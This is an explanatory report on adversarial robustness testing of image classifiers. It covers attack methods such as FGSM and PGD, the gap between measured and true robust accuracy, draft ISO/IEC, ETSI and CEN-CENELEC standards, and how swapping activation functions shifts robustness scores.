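# Can adversarial robustness tests be specified independently of model architecture?

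## What a robustness test fixes and what it measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone deliberately alters its input to cause an error. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. They have studied the problem most closely in image classification, where a model assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, but it also arises in malware detection, speech recognition and language processing. To test robustness, an evaluator attacks the model within stated limits and counts how often it still answers correctly.

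A standards body would want to write one robustness test and apply it to every model. Differences in architecture make this difficult. A model's architecture is its layers, their connections and its nonlinear functions, as distinct from the weights it learns in training. Changing the architecture can raise the score because the model has become harder to fool, or because the test's attack works less well on the new design even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

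The best-known adversarial example is an altered picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the original to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

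Their explanation is largely arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's n pixel values by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε (epsilon) in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by ε × m × n. No single pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the total grows with the number of pixels.

### The limits on the attacker

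Without limits on the attacker, the exercise is trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask evaluators to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to produce any wrong label or a particular one. The central capability is the perturbation budget, the set of changes the attacker may make to an input.

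For images, the budget is usually a maximum size in some norm, a measure of how large a change is. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change and lets the attacker concentrate it in a few places. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses both norms for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, its L-infinity limit is ε = 8/255 and its L2 limit is 0.5. The L-infinity limit lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 levels on the original scale of 0 to 255.

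Each of these budgets allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. But the L2 limit allows the attacker to change one value by half its range, which the L-infinity limit forbids.

The size of ε matters as much as the norm. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small study of one architecture on greyscale pictures of clothing, Durgule (2026) trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The network classified 73.0% of attacked images correctly at that limit and 8.4% at a limit of 0.2. Values of ε above half the pixel range are not sensible, because they let an attacker turn any picture into uniform grey.

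Researchers use norms for convenience, and Carlini and colleagues call threat models based on them highly limited. Someone disguising malware cares whether the program still runs and has no reason to keep the change small. A norm's advantage is that it defines the permitted changes exactly, without reference to the model.

Attackers can have different degrees of knowledge about a model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs, sometimes for a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, based on the long-established principle in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not vice versa.

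The search budget is the effort that the attacker may spend looking for a harmful change, measured in steps, restarts, queries, computation or time. Together with the perturbation budget, it makes up the attack budget. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that a limit on iterations does not equalise the effort of different attacks, because some make two passes through the model per iteration and others make many more. They instead limit the total number of forward and backward passes.

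### True and measured robust accuracy

Once an evaluator has chosen the test inputs and the perturbation budget, every deterministic classifier has a true robust accuracy. It is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change:

R = share of inputs x, with correct label y, for which f(x + δ) = y for every permitted δ

Here f is the model and δ (delta) is the change. If any δ in the budget is harmful, the model loses the point for that input. The definition does not refer to any attack or architecture.

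Almost nobody can compute R exactly for a large network. At 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so a single image has up to about 10^3,780 altered versions. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which in practice means that no known method stays feasible as networks grow. Random sampling does not help much. If a system fails once in a billion cases, an example Carlini and colleagues give, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

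So evaluators run an attack, which proposes an altered version of each input, and report the measured robust accuracy:

M = share of inputs x for which f(x + δₐ) = y, where δₐ is the change that the attack found

An input that survives every permitted change also survives δₐ, which is one of them, so every input that counts towards R also counts towards M. M may also include inputs that survive δₐ but would fail under a permitted change the attack never tried. M is therefore an upper bound on R for any attack, and a better attack brings M closer to R.

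The difference M − R is the measurement gap. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the corresponding quantity in terms of a model's loss and calls it "obscurity to an adversary". A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the given attack misses.

### How the standard attack searches

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual white-box attack. It uses a loss function, whose value is small when the model confidently gives the correct label and grows as the model's confidence in that label falls. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

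1. Start at a random point inside the perturbation budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α (alpha) in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget: return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
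5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times, then look at the label.
6. Restart from other random points if the search budget allows, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label to a wrong one.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, L for the loss and t for the step number:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, is the one-step form. It starts from the original image and takes a single step of the full size ε:

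x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was designed to be fast, not optimal. It is optimal, however, for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. The best direction there is the same everywhere in the budget, so one full step reaches the most damaging point and leaves no measurement gap. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to raise such a model's error on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the best direction changes along the way, so a single step can miss what several small ones would find, and the same attack may leave a large measurement gap.

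*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a deep CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With the same weights and the same L-infinity limit of 8 levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Its true accuracy against the worst-case perturbations within that limit is at most 45.8%, so FGSM overstated it by at least 10.3 percentage points.

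The same authors had reason to think that PGD misses little. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. If that held for all architectures, PGD would be a nearly architecture-neutral test. But their experiments covered only a few networks, and they did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

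A high loss also doesn't always mean a wrong label. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked an adversarially trained network and found that some failed attacks raised the loss as much as successful ones. In the cases they inspected, the model's confidence was spread over several labels, and no wrong label dominated. They attribute part of the evaluation error to the choice of loss and part to the search method. Both parts can vary with the model.

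### Adversarial training

PGD is also the core of the main defence, adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it to give the correct label for the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which the attack changes the input to maximise the loss and training adjusts the weights to minimise that maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used FGSM in this way, and cut one network's error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM, the weaker attack, showed no robustness to PGD. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean drop of 4 to 14 percentage points between models of exactly the same architecture.

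### How an unequal search distorts a comparison

Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack with the same settings on two models, A and B, using 1,000 test images. Both models have a true robust accuracy of 50%, so each is vulnerable on 500 images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Share of vulnerable images that the attack finds | 95% | 80% |
| Vulnerable images found | 475 | 400 |
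| Measured robust accuracy | 52.5% | 60% |
| Measurement gap | 2.5 points | 10 points |

B appears 7.5 points more robust, but the attack accounts for the entire difference. With a pass mark of 55%, B would pass and A would fail. The attack can also reverse the ranking. If B's true value were 45%, the attack would find 440 of its 550 vulnerable images and B would score 56%, which is higher than A's score even though A would be more robust.

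If q is the share of vulnerable inputs that the attack finds, the measurement gap is (1 − q)(1 − R). An attack with the same q on every model would rank the models correctly, but it would understate the differences between them and leave a larger gap on the weaker ones. If q depends on the model's design, the ranking can be wrong.

Gaps in practice can be far larger than in this example. A defence called PixelDefend had scored 75% on CIFAR-10, but it scored below 10% when Uesato and colleagues re-tested it with a stronger attack. For an adversarially trained network, they could show only that the true figure was below the original 47%. Anyone comparing the two original scores would have picked the wrong model. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that the ranking of several adversarially trained networks also changed with the attack used.

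### Three meanings of "independent of architecture"

The phrase can refer to the wording of a test, to its procedure or to its measurement.

A test is independent in wording if its text names no architecture, which is easy to achieve. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) list what must be held constant to rank models fairly by attack: the task, the norm and budget, the attack configuration, the test inputs, the scoring rule and compatible interfaces. They explicitly do not require a shared architecture. They also decline to treat their reference attacks, 50-step PGD and a standard combination of attacks called AutoAttack, as ground truth.

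Independence of procedure means that an evaluator can run the same steps on any model. PGD does not fully qualify because it needs a useful gradient, which a model that rounds its inputs to a few levels may not provide. Black-box attacks run on more designs because they need only the model's outputs, but an attack that runs without error may still find few adversarial examples.

Independence of measurement means that the score has the same measurement gap on every model. Buyers and regulators assume this when they compare two scores or apply one pass mark, but it is the hardest of the three to establish because the gap contains the unknown R. Cinà and colleagues offer a partial check. For each model, they pool the results of about a hundred attack implementations and keep the smallest successful change found for each image. They then rate a single attack from 0 to 1 by how close it comes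 to that pooled result. Different ratings on two models suggest that the attack does not suit both equally well. Equal ratings are weaker evidence that it does, because the check cannot reveal a weakness shared by every attack in the pool.

### Effects on the model and effects on the attack

A robustness test's scores should reflect real differences between architectures, because some designs are more robust and a buyer needs to know which. Mądry and colleagues found, for example, that wider networks fitted adversarial examples better under the same kind of adversarial training, while very small ones gave every image the same label. They argue that the boundary between classes must be more complicated to keep a whole neighbourhood around each image on the correct side, and that a small network cannot represent such a boundary.

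Other design choices leave the harmful inputs where they were and make them harder to find. Gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to an attacker, is the clearest case. Carlini and colleagues observe that it can defeat attacks based on optimisation without reducing the space of harmful changes. An effect of this kind belongs to the attack, and a score that rewards it misleads. A single component may have both effects at once, in which case the observed difference between models A and B is a sum:

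M_B − M_A = (R_B − R_A) + (gap_B − gap_A)

The evaluator sees only the left-hand side. A stronger attack may expose part of the last term, but the two gaps may still differ even if it finds nothing new.

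## The ISO/IEC and European drafts: a fixed perturbation and an open choice of attack

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are preparing a standard, 24029-3, on statistical tests of robustness for neural networks. A companion standard, 24029-2, covers proofs. The draft of 24029-3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is dated 8 December 2025. ISO/IEC circulated it for comment in February and March 2026, and voting closed in April. By June, ISO/IEC's French and Spanish catalogue pages listed a final draft awaiting formal approval, although the English page still showed the earlier stage. The final draft may differ from the December text.

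The draft defines robustness broadly, as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Most of the draft concerns changes that occur without an attacker, such as background noise in a recording, or Austrian speakers using a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany.

Adversarial robustness has its own two-sentence clause at the end. It says an evaluator can measure robustness by computing the misclassification rate of input samples under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". The clause suggests producing the perturbation with FGSM, PGD or techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, and ends the list with "etc". It does not explain how an interpretability technique would produce an altered input.

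Both sentences use "can". In ISO/IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so the clause describes a measurement without requiring anyone to make it. Other parts of the draft require an organisation to identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness, and to specify its robustness objectives and metrics at the start of a project. If it counts adversarial inputs among the risks, it has to evaluate them, but it chooses the method.

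| Element of the test | What the adversarial clause fixes | What the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Misclassification rate | Whether inputs that the model already got wrong count |
| Size of the change | That there is a fixed maximum | Its value |
| Norm | Nothing | L-infinity, L2 or another measure |
| Attack | Nothing, since FGSM and PGD are only examples | Any method |
| Steps, step size and restarts | Nothing | All three |
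| Loss function | Nothing | Which loss the attack tries to raise |
| Adaptation | Nothing | Whether to design the attack for the model under test |

The clause therefore calls for a perturbation budget without setting its size, and does not specify a search budget at all. A separate proposal, ISO/IEC 25959, covers rating the attacker's effort. The clause's wording is independent of architecture, at least among neural networks. Its procedure can be too, because an evaluator who cannot get a useful gradient may choose an attack that does not need one. But the clause does not ensure that the measurement gap is the same across models.

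### Two compliant tests with opposite verdicts

Under the draft's general rule for targeted tests, the organisation sets a threshold before the assessment, and the system "shall be considered robust" if the measured failure rate is below it.

Suppose an organisation applies this rule to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with an L-infinity limit of 8 levels and an illustrative misclassification threshold of 50%. A safety-critical system would need a much lower threshold. The network passes under FGSM, with a misclassification rate of 43.9%, but fails under 20-step PGD, with a rate of 54.2%. Both tests use the same weights and perturbation budget, and the draft names both attacks as suitable.

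The pass is wrong. Because M is an upper bound on R, the true misclassification rate is at least the 54.2% measured with PGD, which exceeds the threshold. A fail is valid for any attack that keeps the altered inputs within the budget, but a pass shows only that one attack did not find enough failures. The rule still lets the organisation call the system robust on the basis of that pass.

The verdict can also depend on how the evaluator counts misclassifications. The same network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images. If the evaluator leaves those images out, the misclassification rate under 20-step PGD is 41.5 out of 87.3, or 47.5%, and the network passes under the stronger attack as well. The phrase "misclassification rate of the input samples" allows either way of counting.

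Elsewhere the draft offers another score, the drop in performance between normal and altered inputs, and gives adversarial testing as an example of its use. This network's performance drops by 31.2 percentage points under FGSM and 41.5 under 20-step PGD, so with a limit of 35 points it would again pass under FGSM and fail under PGD. A drop can also rank models differently from a misclassification rate. A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 65% has a larger drop than one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 55%, but it still classifies more of the attacked images correctly.

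### Thresholds, comparisons and changes of arithmetic

ISO/IEC's rules on thresholds are stricter than its adversarial clause. An organisation must define its thresholds and justify them in its documentation. If it has none when the project starts, it must set one during design and development, taking a baseline performance evaluation into account. The threshold should reflect the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents an organisation from choosing one that its model has already met.

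But the threshold means little unless the attack is also specified. A 50% limit under FGSM is much easier to meet than the same limit under 20-step PGD, and the draft does not tie the threshold to either. As a partial safeguard, the draft requires the organisation to document how it generated its test data, including any tool or algorithm, so a competent assessor can see if the evaluator used only FGSM and object.

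ISO/IEC recommends using two other kinds of metric only to compare models, not as absolute assessments. One kind estimates a lower bound on the smallest change that would alter a model's decision. If the correct label's score exceeds the next highest by a margin g, and that margin can shrink by at most L for each unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than g/L can alter the label. If g is 2 and L is 10, the bound is 0.2. The true value of L is usually too hard to compute, so the method that ISO/IEC cites estimates it with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. If the estimate misses a region where the margin shrinks faster, the bound will be too high. The other kind of metric measures the curvature of the surface formed by the model's outputs, on the theory that more robust models have simpler surfaces.

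It is odd to restrict these metrics to comparison but not the misclassification rate under attack, which also depends on how well a search went. Comparison is also not always the safer use, because an error that varies with the architecture can reverse a ranking.

The draft also covers networks that developers adapt to particular hardware, for example by converting weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers so that the network runs on a cheaper chip. It recommends using statistical methods to check that the adapted network still meets its thresholds. The check shall account, where applicable, for changes in each operation's arithmetic and for any reordering of calculations. Because computers round intermediate results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

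This rule is sensible, but it has the same problem as the original test. Coarse rounding can turn a smooth output into a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. PGD run directly on the converted network may then find fewer harmful changes than it found on the original, so the score may rise even though the network is no more robust. The draft leaves open whether the evaluator should attack the converted network directly, attack the original and transfer the results, or use a method that needs no gradient.

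Later re-evaluations shall reproduce the initial verification and validation. This makes a system's scores comparable over time, but an organisation that only repeats its first test may be using an attack that researchers have since surpassed.

### ETSI's catalogue of attacks

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) took a different approach in *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), a technical report that catalogues testing methods. The report rates 20 ways of generating adversarial examples and gives formulas for many of them. Twelve of the 20 need full knowledge of the model.

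ETSI rates FGSM high for computational efficiency and low for the quality of its examples, meaning how close the altered inputs stay to the originals. It rates PGD low for efficiency and medium for quality, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner low for efficiency and very high for quality. Quality matters under a fixed budget because an attack that finds smaller harmful changes will find more that fit within the budget. So ETSI does not consider the two attacks that ISO/IEC names side by side equally good. But its ratings are single words, and the table does not specify which models they hold for.

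The report also warns that PGD needs careful tuning, especially of the step size. It cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that sets the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in pixel levels. When ε is 8, this gives 10 steps, half as many as in the stronger of Mądry and colleagues' two tests.

Some methods in the catalogue depend explicitly on architecture. The NewtonFool attack exploits the softmax layer, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Neuron coverage, a measure of how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a network, counts the units whose output exceeds a threshold such as zero. ETSI notes that researchers applied it to networks with ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input. The sigmoid activation function's output is always above zero, so at a threshold of zero a single image would fully cover a network built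 from sigmoids. ETSI does not consider coverage sufficient for deciding when to stop testing, and proposes measures of adversarial robustness with a goal set in advance.

ETSI suggests building a database of adversarial examples because they often transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one model also fools others, including models with different architectures. The evaluator could then test every model on the same altered inputs without access to any model's gradients, which might seem to remove the dependence on architecture.

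The measurement would still depend on the model's design. According to ETSI, the factors that help examples transfer between models include the size of the models' input gradients and how well the two models' gradients align. A database made by attacking one family of networks would probably expose more failures in that family than in an unfamiliar design, so the unfamiliar design would score higher just because it was different. Developers could also cheat on a fixed database, and ETSI tells testers to make sure that a system is not designed to recognise the test examples and bypass its normal operation to pass.

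### Article 15 and the European standards

In the European Union, the choice of test may have legal consequences. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not itself set a norm, attack or pass mark.

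*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both deliberate and accidental changes. Article 15 of the Act separates the two. Its fourth paragraph, on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Its fifth, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that technical solutions must address where appropriate. An adversarial test therefore fits most naturally in a European standard on cybersecurity.

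CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, have drafted *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), which dates from May 2026 and is intended to support Article 15(5). Its clause on adversarial testing has headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and executing tests, and making assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. A later heading covers acceptance criteria. The headings cover the right subjects but do not establish whether a provider must use a particular norm, attack or pass mark.

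The draft's introduction mentions a model's architecture among the circumstances that affect how well a security measure works, and acknowledges that techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of AI system. Where a specific technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. If this principle extends to testing techniques, a provider whose model gives no useful gradients could replace a gradient attack with another kind. The standard would then remain usable for unusual designs, but providers would score their models with different attacks.

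CEN-CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for comment until 15 July. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, possibly without the vote that normally follows an enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, from October 2025, a positive enquiry leads straight to publication and comments wait for the next version. An objection to the testing clauses could therefore come too late for the first edition.

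If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that comply with it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An ISO/IEC standard has no such effect on its own.

Robustness in the narrower sense of Article 15 is further behind. The European committee had planned to cover it together with accuracy in prEN 18229-2, and comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a Serbian catalogue entry. The committee has since divided the series differently, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* pages now list transparency as Part 2 and accuracy as Part 4. Robustness became a separate project, prEN 18229-5, on 4 August 2026, and its entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listings includes no draft text. An older, non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, can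 mislead readers because it directs them to Part 2.

### The case for an open method, and its cost

A good reason not to write a single attack into a standard is that attacks become outdated faster than standards are revised. ISO/IEC published *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the overview that forms Part 1 of the 24029 series, in March 2021, and Part 3 was still a draft more than five years later. If a standard had prescribed the weaker attack used for PixelDefend's original score, that defence could have kept passing until the next revision.

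Systems also differ too much for a single test procedure. The draft of Part 3 covers text, speech, images, time series and tables, and a limit of 8 pixel levels cannot be applied to a sentence. Part 1 describes robustness evaluation as case-specific, because organisations need different goals and metrics. It also calls the subject an open area of research and notes that evaluators usually combine several methods. An adaptive attack is particularly hard to prescribe, since the evaluator has to design it around a model that may not exist when the committee writes the standard.

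Results obtained under the ISO/IEC draft can be hard to compare. Two suppliers could follow the draft and report a misclassification rate of 30%, one after a single step of FGSM in the L2 norm and the other after thousands of PGD steps in the L-infinity norm. Comparing these rates would reveal almost nothing about which supplier's system is more robust. The draft does not require different organisations to meet Wang and colleagues' conditions for a fair ranking.

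However, the arguments for openness apply more to the attack than to the norm, the value of ε or the counting rule, because new attacks make only older attacks obsolete. A committee could fix the other three for one type of system, such as a classifier of small colour images, and still leave room for better attacks. It could also require a minimum attack and let evaluators add stronger ones. An input would fail if any attack found a harmful change, so adding attacks could not raise the measured robust accuracy.

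Requiring a minimum attack would prevent a model from passing on FGSM results alone. It would not by itself make scores comparable across architectures, because the measurement gap could still differ between them.

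## Activation functions: how much the score moves when one component changes

An activation function converts the number that each unit computes from its inputs into the number that the unit passes on. Replacing it is one of the smallest changes a developer can make to an architecture. It often takes one line of code and leaves the layers, connections and number of weights unchanged. Comparing two networks that differ only in this function is therefore a fairly clean way to see how much a robustness score depends on architecture.

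Researchers have reported effects ranging from a 9-point gain to a 4-point loss for the same replacement. The score may change because training works better or worse with the new function and ends at different weights, or because the function lets the network represent a more robust classifier than it could before. It is also possible that only the measurement gap changed.

### Formulas, slopes and curvature

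Linear layers with no nonlinear function between them are equivalent to a single linear layer. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, supplies the nonlinearity by leaving positive inputs unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Softplus, SiLU and GELU have a similar shape but bend gradually where ReLU has a corner.

| Function | Formula | Slope at zero | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
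| ReLU | max(0, x) | Jumps from 0 to 1 | Infinite |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eˣ) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SiLU, also called Swish | x · s(x) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | 0.5 | 0.80 |

Here s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, and researchers in this area call its largest value the function's curvature. For SiLU the calculation is short:

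f(x) = x · s(x)

f′(x) = s(x) + x · s′(x)

f″(x) = 2s′(x) + x · s″(x)

The sigmoid's slope is s′(x) = s(x)(1 − s(x)), which equals 1/4 at zero. The term x · s″(x) is zero there, so f″(0) = 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. This is the maximum of f″, because s′(x) peaks at zero and x · s″(x) is never positive.

### A gain of nine points on ImageNet

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) made the early case for smooth activation functions. It used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and a residual network such as ResNet-50 also has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output.

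The training attack was single-step PGD, the version that needs the least computation, with an L-infinity limit of 4 pixel levels. The test attack used the same limit but took 200 steps. The network classified 33.0% of attacked images correctly with ReLU and 42.3% with SiLU. Switching to SiLU also raised accuracy on unaltered images slightly, from 68.8% to 69.7%. Every smooth function tested improved accuracy on attacked images by at least 5.7 points over ReLU. Tripling the network's depth while keeping ReLU raised that accuracy to only 39.4%.

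They attribute the difference to the quality of gradients during training. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, once to alter the images and once to update the weights. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a gradient computed at one point can become misleading when a small step pushes some units' inputs across zero. A smooth function should help the training attack find harder examples and make the weight updates on them more effective.

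They tested this by separating training from architecture. A network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradients in a backward pass, and a programmer can make the backward pass use the slope of a different function from the one in the forward pass. They kept ReLU in every forward pass but, during training, replaced its slope in some backward passes with the slope of a sharpened softplus, (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx)) with α = 10.

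| Where training used the softplus slope | Accuracy on unaltered images | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack on the training images | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four finished networks used ReLU and had the same architecture, so the 3.9-point gain came from training. Using the softplus in the forward pass as well raised the score to 38.7%. About two-thirds of the softplus's total gain therefore required no change to the finished model's architecture. The experiment does not split SiLU's larger gain in this way.

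More computation did not make up for the poor gradients. Using a two-step attack in training raised the score by 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8.

Smooth functions also differ from ReLU because they give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which might have caused their higher scores. Xie and colleagues therefore built a smooth function that outputs exactly zero for every negative input, and it still reached 40.3%. They also varied a in ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and a(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. ELU is smooth when a = 1, but its slope jumps at zero for other values. Raising a to 2 lowered the score by 7.9 points, while the same change in a version of ELU that stays smooth lowered it by 0.5.

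There is good evidence that smoothness helps training in this setting. But a single-step training attack is weak, so better gradients have a lot of room to help.

### The same replacement in other experiments

Xie and colleagues had already found evidence that the result might not carry over. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller residual network, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did considerably worse than ReLU. Its training error was also 4.1 points higher, so the network fit even its training images less well.

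Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained with a stronger attack, 10-step PGD, and tested on CIFAR-10 with a combination of attacks that included parts of AutoAttack. SiLU scored 0.8 points higher than ReLU, and 1.13 points higher when they added 500,000 images from outside the dataset to the training data. The order of the other functions changed between the two settings, and they concluded that ReLU remained a good choice.

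Those gains are small enough for chance to matter. Ten training runs of the ReLU baseline averaged 50.80%, with a spread of ±0.23 points. For each setting in the comparison, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on separate validation images. SiLU's advantage is probably real, but some of the reordering among the other functions may be noise.

Several later papers include the same replacement. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (*Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, 2022) and Singla, Singla and colleagues (*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, 2021) trained on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD. Yu, Su and Zhu (*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, 2026) used a newer form of adversarial training with more elaborate data augmentation.

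| Study | Network and data | Test attack | Change when SiLU replaces ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD, 200 steps | +9.3 points |
| Gowal and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack components and a further attack | +0.8 |
| Dai and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | −3.6 |
| Dai and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 with 6 million synthetic images | AutoAttack | −4.2 |
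| Dai and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | −1.1 |
| Singla and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps, 5 restarts | −1.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | −3.3 |

The second and third rows are the most informative pair. Both groups used a 28-layer Wide ResNet, the same dataset, a 10-step training attack, nearly the same perturbation limit and similar test attacks, but SiLU gained 0.8 points in one study and lost 3.6 in the other. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from training details.

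Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) identified some of those details in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained more than 1,200 networks in all and compared activation functions across several network sizes and three datasets. Under basic adversarial training, with 100 passes through the data, ReLU beat the smooth functions in most cases. Under an advanced version on CIFAR-10, with 400 passes, larger batches and averaging of the weights over time, the smooth functions did better, especially SiLU.

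Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero during training to discourage overfitting, had a large influence. Huang and colleagues found that different activation functions needed different amounts of it. Smooth functions also worked well only if the developer exempted the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation from weight decay. Batch normalisation is a layer that standardises the numbers passing through the network and then rescales them. The exemption helped determine which activation function performed best, although few people would consider it part of the architecture and it does not appear in a diagram of the finished model.

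They also found that placing the activation function before the convolution instead of after it substantially improved the robustness of the basic block used in Wide ResNets. A description of this part of a model's design therefore needs to include the activation function's position as well as its name.

### Low curvature and overfitting

Singla and colleagues proposed that curvature matters more than smoothness. They started from a theoretical argument that, in a two-layer network, the curvature of the output with respect to the input depends directly on the second derivative of the activation function. All else being equal, lower curvature means that the nearest harmful change to the input is further away. They present this as an intuition and do not claim to prove that lower curvature always increases robustness.

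Their experiments mainly concern overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones. On CIFAR-10, the ReLU network finished training with a measured robust accuracy of 82.5% on training images and 49.3% on test images. The SiLU network finished with 56.2% and 48.9%. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 33 points to 7, but only because the SiLU network did worse on the training images.

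The comparison also depends on when training stops. In adversarial training, robustness on new images often peaks and then declines, so developers tend to keep the version that did best on validation images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the final SiLU network scored 24.3% and the final ReLU network 18.8%. The best saved versions scored 25.8% and 25.9%, so an evaluator would find an advantage for SiLU only by testing the final networks.

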